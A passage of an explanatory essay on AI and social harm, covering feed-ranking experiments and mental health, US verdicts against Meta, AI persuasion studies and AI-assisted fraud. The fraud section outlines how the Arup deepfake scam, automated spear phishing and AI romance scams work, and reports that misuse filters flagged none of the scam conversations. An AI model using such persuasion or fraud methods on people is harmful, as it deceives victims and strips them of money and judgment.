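To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers have to leave people on the platform and change only the order of the posts they see. Andrew Guess and colleagues did this with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). The experiment included more than 20,000 people each on Facebook and Instagram, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which confirms that engagement ranking increases use, as companies intended. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not measurably change.

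Two later findings weaken that null result. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had adjusted its algorithm around the election to show less untrustworthy news than usual, so the comparison was not with the normal version. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) found that turning an algorithm off does not undo the effects of turning it on. Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative opinions on several issues, but switching to the chronological feed did not move users back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear in the chronological feed, so an experiment that only turns the algorithm off can miss the effects it has already had.

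Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran a feed experiment without a company's permission. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), about 1,250 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and then moved those posts up or down in their X feeds. Over ten days of the 2024 campaign, the reranking shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. It also affected how angry and sad they felt while reading.

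Milli and colleagues asked how individual tweets made people feel, Piccardi's group asked about passing emotions, and the experiments by Guess and Gauthier mainly measured political outcomes. None of these experiments used a clinical scale of depression or anxiety as a main outcome. The oldest large experiment on mood, by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), hid some positive or negative posts from nearly 690,000 Facebook users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative words, but the largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, and the words people post are a poor measure of how they feel.

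Engagement ranking selects posts that people would rather not see, but the further claim that it makes people ill remains a plausible guess. An experiment could test this claim by changing the ranking for a random group of users and measuring depression six months later. Social media companies could run one without much trouble, but outside researchers would struggle because a browser extension cannot reorder the feed in a phone app, where people do most of their scrolling.

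### The dispute over teenagers

The most prominent argument about social media concerns adolescents. In the United States, the number of people aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, and the trend among younger teenagers was also bad. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause. He says that children who moved their social lives onto phones in the early 2010s lost sleep, attention and time with friends, and that social media harmed girls most.

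Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *The great rewiring* (2024), a review of the book, that the research does not support such a large claim. Hundreds of studies have found small, mixed or no associations. When social media use and distress are linked over time, she argues, it is often because young people who already have problems use social media more or differently.

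*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) is an influential analysis that found only a weak link between the two. Survey data allow many reasonable choices about which questions to use and what to control for, and a researcher can get a striking result by choosing selectively. So Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in thousands of ways on data from more than 350,000 adolescents. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. In one of their datasets, wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with wellbeing than technology use did.

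Haidt, Jean Twenge and colleagues replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) that this average should not combine television with Instagram, or boys with girls. Haidt has since argued that for girls and social media alone the correlation is between 0.15 and 0.20, which would account for 2% to 4% of the variation. That is up to ten times as much as 0.4%, but it still leaves at least 96% to other factors, and a correlation of any size does not show whether social media use or poor mental health came first.

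His other reply is that experiments on individuals may understate the harm. If a whole class has moved its social life online, a girl who leaves alone may feel worse, even though she might feel much better if everyone left. This is a good argument, and the college study partly tests it, because Facebook reached whole campuses at once. The study's estimate of 0.085 standard deviations is about the same as the 0.04 to 0.09 that Allcott and his colleagues found when individuals left. A very large group effect would probably have produced a wider gap. But the populations, questions and years differ, and college students in 2005 could still meet in person far more easily than a 13-year-old whose friends are all on their phones.

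The two sides disagree less than their books and reviews suggest. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues reported in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022) that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. A small average effect can hide a larger one on some children. Whether social media explains most of the rise in teenage depression is a separate, much harder question. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, but warned that this estimate depends on relatively strong assumptions.

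Meta argues that there is as much evidence of benefit to older adolescents as of harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). Its lawyers also told a federal court that the states' core claims must fail because the standard manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not list social media addiction. That may matter in court, but a product can harm people's mental health even if they don't meet the definition of an addict, and none of the effects described above depends on that diagnosis.

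### What the juries decided

Two American juries returned verdicts against Meta over these harms within two days of each other in March 2026, though they decided quite different questions.

The Los Angeles case concerned one woman, Kaley, whom the court papers call K.G.M. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said they contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) contained seven questions about Meta, including whether the company was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, whether it knew or should have known of the danger to minors, whether it failed to warn of it, and whether these failures were a "substantial factor" in harming her. The jury answered yes to all seven and also found YouTube liable. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and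 assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, as CBS News reported in *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

A substantial factor need not be the only or even the main cause. Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her troubles. YouTube said she had averaged one minute a day watching its short videos. The jurors could accept much of this and still find both companies liable. Two of the twelve dissented on negligence and harm, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design*.

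The judge also told jurors to disregard the content Kaley had seen, because Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. This excluded the question most relevant to ranking, since a ranking algorithm does most of its harm, if it does any, through the content it selects. Her lawyers concentrated on endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications (Hindustan Times, *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*). The jury decided that the design of these apps harmed one person, but it did not decide that engagement ranking did. The claims that treated the apps as defective products never reached the jury, because the court held that platforms are not products (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July.

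In New Mexico, the state itself sued Meta. The jury found that the company had broken a consumer protection law by misleading people about safety and by taking unfair advantage of children's inexperience. MLex reports that jurors counted 37,500 violations of each kind, which came to $375 million at the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. One juror told reporters that the number of violations was a compromise, which suggests that it was not a count of harmed teenagers (WTOP, *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, 2026).

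The judge then decided the rest of the case without the jury. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and held that its platforms were a public nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even where that damages teenagers' health. This is the closest any of these courts has come to endorsing the argument about feeds. But he did not order Meta to change its recommendations, because that would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

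No other jury has reached a verdict, because the companies have settled. Tennessee settled with Meta during a jury trial in Nashville (Hall, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit*, 2026). Twenty-nine states took Meta to trial in Oakland on August 18 and sought up to $1.4 trillion. Before the end of the month, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every state and territory and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. The second Los Angeles trial ended on November 2, when Snap, the last defendant, settled (CNA, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). More than 3,000 claims by individuals and 1,300 by school districts had been filed by August (The Straits Times, *Why social media giants are on trial in the US*, 2026).

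A settlement shows what a company will pay to avoid a verdict and the publicity of a trial, not whether its feed caused harm. The verdicts are better evidence, but mostly of what Meta and YouTube knew and failed to tell people. The studies remain the better guide to how much harm feeds do across a population.

### From feeds to stronger AI

Recommender feeds show that a profitable product can do harm nobody intended, and that society reacts slowly when the harm is diffuse. Facebook opened in 2004, and the first jury verdicts came 22 years later. If a new AI product did the same kind of damage much faster, the courts would not help within five years.

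It is less clear that a stronger algorithm must do more harm, because greater capability makes a feed better at whatever its owner has chosen to maximise. In the example with three posts, an algorithm too crude to predict anything would order them randomly and put the insult at the top a third of the time. A perfect predictor of engagement would put the insult there every time, while a perfect predictor of the user's own later rating, which would take as much skill, would always show her the tax guide. Companies have had strong reasons to choose engagement, and generative AI could make matters worse by writing the insult most likely to engage each user, whereas today's feeds can only choose among existing posts.

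Ranking algorithms improved enormously between 2005 and 2020, which allows a rough check on this step. If the harm grew with their power, leaving Facebook or Instagram in 2020 should have helped people far more than Facebook's arrival had hurt students 15 years earlier. The estimated benefit was 0.060 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.041 for leaving Instagram, compared with an estimated harm of 0.085 from Facebook's arrival. The comparison is crude, because the 2020 participants were adults of all ages who left individually for a few weeks, and users may have learned to protect themselves. Still, it gives no sign that harm rises steeply as algorithms become more powerful.

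The effect would have to grow much larger to become catastrophic. If mental health follows a bell curve and 25% of young people are depressed to begin with, AI that doubled the effect found at the colleges, to 0.17 standard deviations, would raise the share to about 31%. That would be a grave public health problem, but not a breakdown of society. If AI multiplied the effect by ten, the share would be about 57%, which could fairly be called a catastrophe. No study suggests a multiplier near ten, but researchers have not measured it for AI systems that hold conversations or produce their own content.

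Sadness is also unsuited to causing a sudden breakdown because, like private delusions, it doesn't make people act together. The experiment on X is more worrying in this respect, although it had nothing to do with mental health. An algorithm moved people's opinions in one direction, and the change persisted without the algorithm because it had altered whom they followed. The shift was modest, and it is unknown whether anyone at X intended it. But a feed's owner could cause such a shift on purpose with the technology X had in 2023, and without the many fake accounts an outsider would need.

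## Experiments on how well AI persuades

X's algorithm moved people's opinions by choosing among posts that others had written, but a chatbot can write its own arguments and answer each objection. It is also far easier to study than a feed, because researchers don't need a platform's cooperation. Researchers have run several large experiments, which are the best evidence on whether people are as easy to manipulate as the LessWrong reader thought.

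### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how much they agree with a policy statement, from 0 to 100. Each is then randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group chats with a model instructed to argue for the statement. The control group either chats with a model about something neutral or doesn't chat at all. Then everyone rates the statement again.

As in the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, the effect is the difference between the two groups' changes. People in the control group may change their answers slightly just because they see the question twice. If the first group rises by 11 percentage points and the control group by 2, the effect is 9 points. If the groups are large, random assignment makes it unlikely that some other difference between them explains the result.

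An effect of 9 points on this scale does not mean that 9% of people changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees. Other experiments measure the share of people who support a policy, so an effect of 9 points in those experiments means nine more supporters in every hundred people.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported what were then the largest experiments of this kind, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants earned their fee after two exchanges with the model, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

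The researchers varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training with 10 times as much computation | 1.6 |
| Training with 100 times as much computation | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 |
| Extra training for persuasion, on open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
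| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The figures for computation come from a trend line, which suggests that bigger models will persuade somewhat better, but not that a machine with irresistible arguments is one or two generations away. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned to predict text. This changed their persuasiveness by more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

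For the extra persuasion training, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the best prediction. This method raised a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. Large companies therefore cannot keep this ability to themselves by guarding their best models.

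Using personal information to tailor the message to each person, a common worry about AI persuasion, added no more than 1 point with any of the three methods tested. The number of factual claims the model made mattered most. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

Those claims were also less accurate. A search-enabled model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all claims in the experiments accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts in its arguments, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive conditions generally had the most errors. This could mean either that falsehoods persuade or that a model pressed for more facts makes more mistakes. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested this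 by telling one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The errors seem to be a by-product of pressing the model for facts, but they still mislead people.

The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

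### Against debaters and canvassers

Societies already live with a great deal of skilled human persuasion, so AI adds a new danger only if it is better, cheaper or more plentiful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first posted in June 2026, compared AI with human experts in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations.

The human persuaders included ordinary people from an online panel, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The debaters prepared in advance, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Participants chatted by text and were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

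AI moved opinions by about 14 points compared with the control group. The debaters moved them by 6.0 points less than AI, and the canvassers by 5.9 points less. The debaters' gap fell to 4.1 points after the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments.

The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster, than the debaters. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Writing a lot quickly is a more ordinary ability than the superhuman emotional intelligence that the LessWrong reader feared. It may also matter less in speech, because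 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud.

Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). If this holds outside the experiment, an audience's common sense won't do much to limit false claims by persuasive AI.

In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI's advantage came mostly from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage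 points higher with the AI. The canvassers had to type, though they probably did not learn to canvass that way.

The effects faded in both experiments. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

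### Voters in a real campaign

Most people know whom they want as president, though they may hold their opinions on policy loosely. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran the main experiment in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* before the 2024 American election. More than 2,000 people chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

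The effect is larger than that of advertising but less than half the 9.4 points that Hackenburg's group found on policy questions. Strong prior commitments are a likely reason for the gap, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Lin's group found larger effects in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the published version, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

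The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they were at least willing to listen. The experiment took place during a real campaign but did not reproduce how voters come across political messages in one.

Whether AI persuades better than advertising depends on the advertisement and the model. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that a chatbot and a three-minute video by a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points. They chose the video because it had worked very well in earlier research, but shorter campaign advertisements on three issues also matched a chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) later tested seven newer models and found that they outperformed campaign advertisements.

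### From opinions to actions

To cause a catastrophe, AI persuasion would have to get people to do something, or to stop doing something their society needs. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

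Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the AI's effect on people's opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with its effect on whether they signed. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the methods. Ranking models by how far they move opinions may therefore be a poor guide to which ones could get people to act.

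Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while behaviour changed mainly among people who did. AI mobilised sympathisers more than it made converts. This is reassuring about harmful acts, because few people sympathise with mass murder. It is less reassuring about Martin's scenario of terrorist recruitment, because recruiters need only a few skilled people and can look for them among those who already partly agree.

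Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing, and participants donated money they had just received. The experiments show that AI can prompt small, easy actions, but not how far this extends to dangerous ones. The evidence on dangerous actions comes from individual cases like those in the lawsuits against OpenAI, where months of conversation may have mattered more than any single argument.

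### From a shift in opinion to votes

To influence an election, a campaign has to reach people and keep them in the conversation, and the effect has to last until they vote. Chen and colleagues call getting people's attention the "receive" step and changing their minds the "accept" step. Most experiments skip the first by paying participants. The whole calculation is a multiplication:

people × share reached × share who converse × effect × share of the effect that persists

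To measure the receive step, Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. In their experiment on immigration, the chatbot's effect was about 13 points immediately and 5 points a month later, so about 38% of it persisted. The middle column below applies these figures to 130 million people, about half of all American adults. The right-hand column shows a hypothetical case in which a company biases a popular chatbot towards one side.

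| | Advertisements for a chatbot | A chatbot people already use |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the target group | 130 million | 130 million |
| Share reached | 100% | 40% |
| Share of those who converse about politics | 0.88% | 10% |
| Share persuaded at once | 13% | 13% |
| Share of the effect left after a month | 38% | 38% |
| People still persuaded | about 57,000 | about 260,000 |

In the first case, an effect that looks large in the experiment changes the minds of fewer than one adult in 2,000. A shift that small could still decide a very close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Florida cast about 6% of the national vote, so 57,000 changed votes spread evenly over the country would have included about 3,400 in Florida. But ordinary advertising or bad weather can also decide an election that close.

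Both results are probably too high. They are based on the assumptions that a change of opinion about one policy counts as a vote and that a chatbot works as well on the general public as on people in a paid survey. They also don't account for the other side, which can use the same technology and cancel much of the effect.

The hard part is getting people to start a conversation. When Chen and colleagues advertised without offering a payment, each conversation cost them $3.68. Only 5 cents of that went on the AI and the rest on getting someone to start typing, so even free and perfectly fluent AI would have saved them very little.

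The researchers estimated that lastingly changing one person's mind costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with YouTube advertisements. This comparison depends on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey survives in real life. The researchers asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%, but used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median answer, YouTube would cost about $7 per person persuaded, and the chatbot would be roughly seven to ten times as expensive.

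### Attention and trust

The researchers regard attention as the main bottleneck. AI works best in long arguments about politics, but few people will sit through one with a machine unless somebody pays them. In the debate study, Hackenburg and colleagues note that how often people see a message varies far more than how persuasive each message is, so a mediocre message with a huge audience can easily beat a brilliant one with a small audience.

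Distrust of machines seems to be a weaker barrier. Chen's group told some participants they were talking to an AI and had the chatbot pose as a human to others, and found no meaningful difference in how much it persuaded the two groups. People also come to trust a chatbot they use often, as the engineer did with Charlotte, but in all these experiments the persuader was a stranger. A chatbot that people have confided in for a year might shift their views by considerably more than 13 points.

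People now talk to chatbots by choice and at length, which is the best reply to the objection about attention. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and nobody had to pay them a dollar each to use it. In the table, moving from an advertisement to a chatbot that people already use raises the result more than fourfold, even though only 4% of adults in the target group discuss politics with it. All of this increase comes from the larger audience, since the persuasion is no stronger.

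This reply is right about the company that runs the chatbot, but it applies much less to outsiders. A foreign government or an extremist group would still have to attract people to its own chatbot or flood the places where they already spend time. The greatest danger therefore comes from the few companies with an audience and from anyone who can give them orders. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, such a company could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

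It is also unclear whether repeated conversations build on each other. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each moves their opinion by 12 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The total shift is 12 points after the first conversation and 12 + 0.4 × 12 = 16.8 after the second, and it approaches 12 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 20 after many. By then, it falls back to about 8 before each new conversation. On these assumptions, constant persuasion keeps a person away from their old opinion, but the total shift never exceeds 20 points.

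The true ceiling could be higher, because the effect may fade more slowly than 60% a month. At that rate, 1% or less would be left after five months, but Hackenburg's group found 14% of the AI's effect left after five to ten months. The ceiling could also be lower, because people may tire of the same arguments. A year-long experiment could measure this, and would be more useful for judging the risk than another comparison with debaters.

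These experiments support the premise that manipulation is easy, in the sense that AI can move a willing listener's opinion by several points for a few cents. They give little evidence that AI can drive large numbers of people to wild actions. The effects are modest for most people and fade within months, and the hardest part is getting anyone to listen. A political movement has to overcome all of these limits, but a fraudster needs only a few people to listen and act once.

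## AI in the fraud industry

In January 2024, fraudsters used deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice, to deceive a man who worked in finance at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees. He did what they asked, and Arup lost about $25 million. This is probably still the best-known deepfake fraud.

### The call to Arup

The man received an email that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, inviting him to a group video call about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. On the call he saw fake versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The fraudsters had imitated them using YouTube footage of the real people, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video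 conference scam* (2024).

The police believe the fraudsters recorded the whole meeting in advance and did not interact with the man during it, according to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator. Retellings often suggest instead that he talked with live deepfakes. The fake chief financial officer gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* adds that the fraudsters used emails and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable. Within a week, the man made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

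He was right to be suspicious, but he tested his suspicion on a call that the suspects had arranged. Asking anyone on the screen a question would probably have exposed the recording. However, a police inspector told The Standard that subordinates don't generally interrupt their bosses, and that scammers pretend to be in a hurry so that nobody asks for clarification. After the call, he could still have rung head office on a number he already knew before making any of the 15 transfers.

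Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, calls the case "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), because nobody broke into the firm's systems. He later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. The attempt took about 45 minutes, and the result wasn't very convincing. But the Hong Kong fraud required only a recording that looked plausible for the length of a meeting and a viewer who would not interrupt.

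Such cases were rare at the time. The legislator cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in early 2024. The police replied that they had received three cases since they began counting in 2023. In the first 11 months of 2023, they recorded 31,843 technology crimes of all kinds, with losses of HK$5.1 billion.

### What AI makes cheaper

In most scams, the fraudster finds a target, makes contact, wins the target's trust (often by posing as someone else), asks for money, and moves it out of reach. AI can reduce the labor needed for every step before the request. It can gather what a person has published online, write a fluent first message in any major language, keep up a conversation for weeks, and imitate the target's boss or grandchild. Criminals could do all of this before, but it took skilled people a lot of time.

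AI helps much less with moving the money, which still takes bank accounts and people to hold them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), compiled from complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes an elderly property buyer in Missouri who received false payment instructions in March 2025 and sent more than $1.3 million to a stranger's account. The account's owner was also a victim, whom the fraudsters had told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The following month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, which by then knew about the account, raised the alarm, and the sending bank recalled the money. Fraudsters reuse accounts because new accounts are hard to get, and each account leaves records.

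AI is of some use even here. In one of the three Hong Kong cases, a gang used stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for loans online, and fraudsters might be able to open bank accounts the same way. Cryptocurrency also lets them move the money part of the way without banks, and it was involved in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

### Testing AI as a fraudster

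Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested the early stages in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Phishing emails try to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password, and spear phishing tailors the email to one person. The researchers sent harmless imitations to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked the link.

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
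|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (ordinary phishing emails) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, which also researched the target | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking its work | 56% |

With only about 25 people in a group, each of the higher figures could be off by 20 percentage points. The experiment can't show whether AI or the experts are better, but it does show that AI can do a competent job without help. A criminal who could pay experts to work on a hundred targets can now use AI to give something like the same attention to a hundred thousand.

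Tailoring a phishing email to its target probably matters more than whether a person or a chatbot writes it. In 2025, Reuters and Heiding sent chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked, roughly the rate for ordinary phishing. In political experiments by Hackenburg's group, using personal information to tailor arguments made them hardly any more persuasive. Tailoring plausibly helps more in phishing because an email about a project you are working on looks as if it comes from someone you know, whereas an argument about taxes is much the same whoever reads it.

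*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines scams that begin as a friendship or romance and end in a fake investment. For a week, participants exchanged texts with partners without knowing which were human operators and which were AI. They trusted the AI more, and 46% of them agreed to a harmless request from it, compared with 18% for the humans. The sample was small, a real scam of this kind can last for months, and a harmless request is much easier to grant than one for $50,000. Still, the result suggests that an AI can win someone's trust without a human operator. Safety filters meant to catch misuse flagged none of the conversations, perhaps because almost every message in a romance scam is innocent when read alone.

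### The people who do the typing

Many scammers are victims themselves. According to the FBI, organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and use trafficked people as forced labour. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office cited credible estimates of at least 120,000 people forced to work in online scams in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia. Recruiters typically lure them with false job offers, and guards keep them in closed compounds.

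Gressel's group also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. They concluded that language models were already widely used there, and that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that AI could take over. If AI took over all of it, the same staff could handle about 7.7 times as many targets (1 ÷ 0.13). That is an upper limit, because the number of people with savings to steal would not grow and somebody would still have to move the money.

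The effect on the captives is hard to predict. The gangs might need fewer of them, or each captive might become more profitable to hold. The gangs already use AI and still hold many people, which suggests that software has not yet replaced the captives.

### How much money is involved

The FBI received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million (4.3% of the total).

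| Type | All reported losses | In complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $0.93 billion | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

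In business email compromise, fraudsters pose as a boss or supplier to get a company to pay them, as they did at Arup. The $30 million reported for AI-assisted cases is only a little more than Arup lost through a single call in Hong Kong. Either frauds like Arup's are very rare in the United States, or most companies don't know or don't report that AI was involved.

The FBI argues that the large gap between AI-related losses and total investment fraud losses shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The gap would be just as large if most of those scams did not use AI, so it does not show this. The claim is still very plausible, because a well-written message does not reveal whether a person or an AI wrote it.

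The label can also overstate AI's role. A complaint counts as "AI related" if it mentions AI at all, so a complaint from someone who paid for a worthless AI trading program would qualify even if a person wrote the entire sales pitch.

A survey avoids some of these problems, because it reaches people who never complained. For Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), 5,173 American adults answered questions about the previous year. About 5.8% said a scammer had personally deceived them into losing money, and their average loss was $4,371. With 267 million adults in the country, the total is:

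0.058 × 267 million × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few very large losses greatly raise the average. Only 13% of the scams had reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, or federal law enforcement. Respondents said 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake.

This 12% is a share of cases, not of money. It is based on the 472 respondents who reported a scam in their household, so it represents the equivalent of about 57 people who thought they had noticed AI. Gallup warns that respondents may have found it difficult to tell whether AI was used.

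Other estimates of American losses are higher. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) cites an FTC estimate of $196 billion a year, adjusted for under-reporting. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates losses of $148.2 billion for 2025, of which $6.3 billion involved AI. That share, 4.3%, is the same as the FBI's, but it does not confirm the FBI's figure, because the Federation started from the FBI's data and seems to have multiplied every category by about seven.

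### An estimate of AI's share

For the whole world, the figure most people cite is $442 billion a year, from the *Global State of Scams* report (2025) by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry-backed group that surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 countries. No comparable survey measures AI's share worldwide, so the best anyone can do is to borrow the American shares:

- With the FBI's share: 4.3% × $442 billion ≈ $19 billion a year
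- With Gallup's share: 12% × $442 billion ≈ $53 billion a year

Every number in this calculation is uncertain. The Alliance put global losses at $442 billion, but a year earlier it had put them at more than $1 trillion. Fraud surely did not fall by half in a year, so the method must account for most of the difference. The $442 billion is also hard to reconcile with the American estimates, since the United States would account for 15% of it on Gallup's figure and 44% on the FTC's. The Alliance's figure comes from a survey of consumers, so it leaves out losses at companies like Arup.

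The upper figure also assumes that AI's share of the money lost equals its share of cases. In the FBI's data, a complaint that mentions AI involves about twice the average loss, largely because many of these complaints concern investments. If the same were true of Gallup's cases, AI's share of the money would be about 23%, or $102 billion worldwide. Applying American shares to other countries is also a guess. AI may matter more where few foreign criminals speak the language, and less where fraudsters mostly use the telephone and labour is cheap.

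A range from under $10 billion to over $100 billion would be easier to defend than $19 billion to $53 billion. Even a perfect count of fraud involving AI would overstate the fraud that AI caused, since many of these scams would have worked without it.

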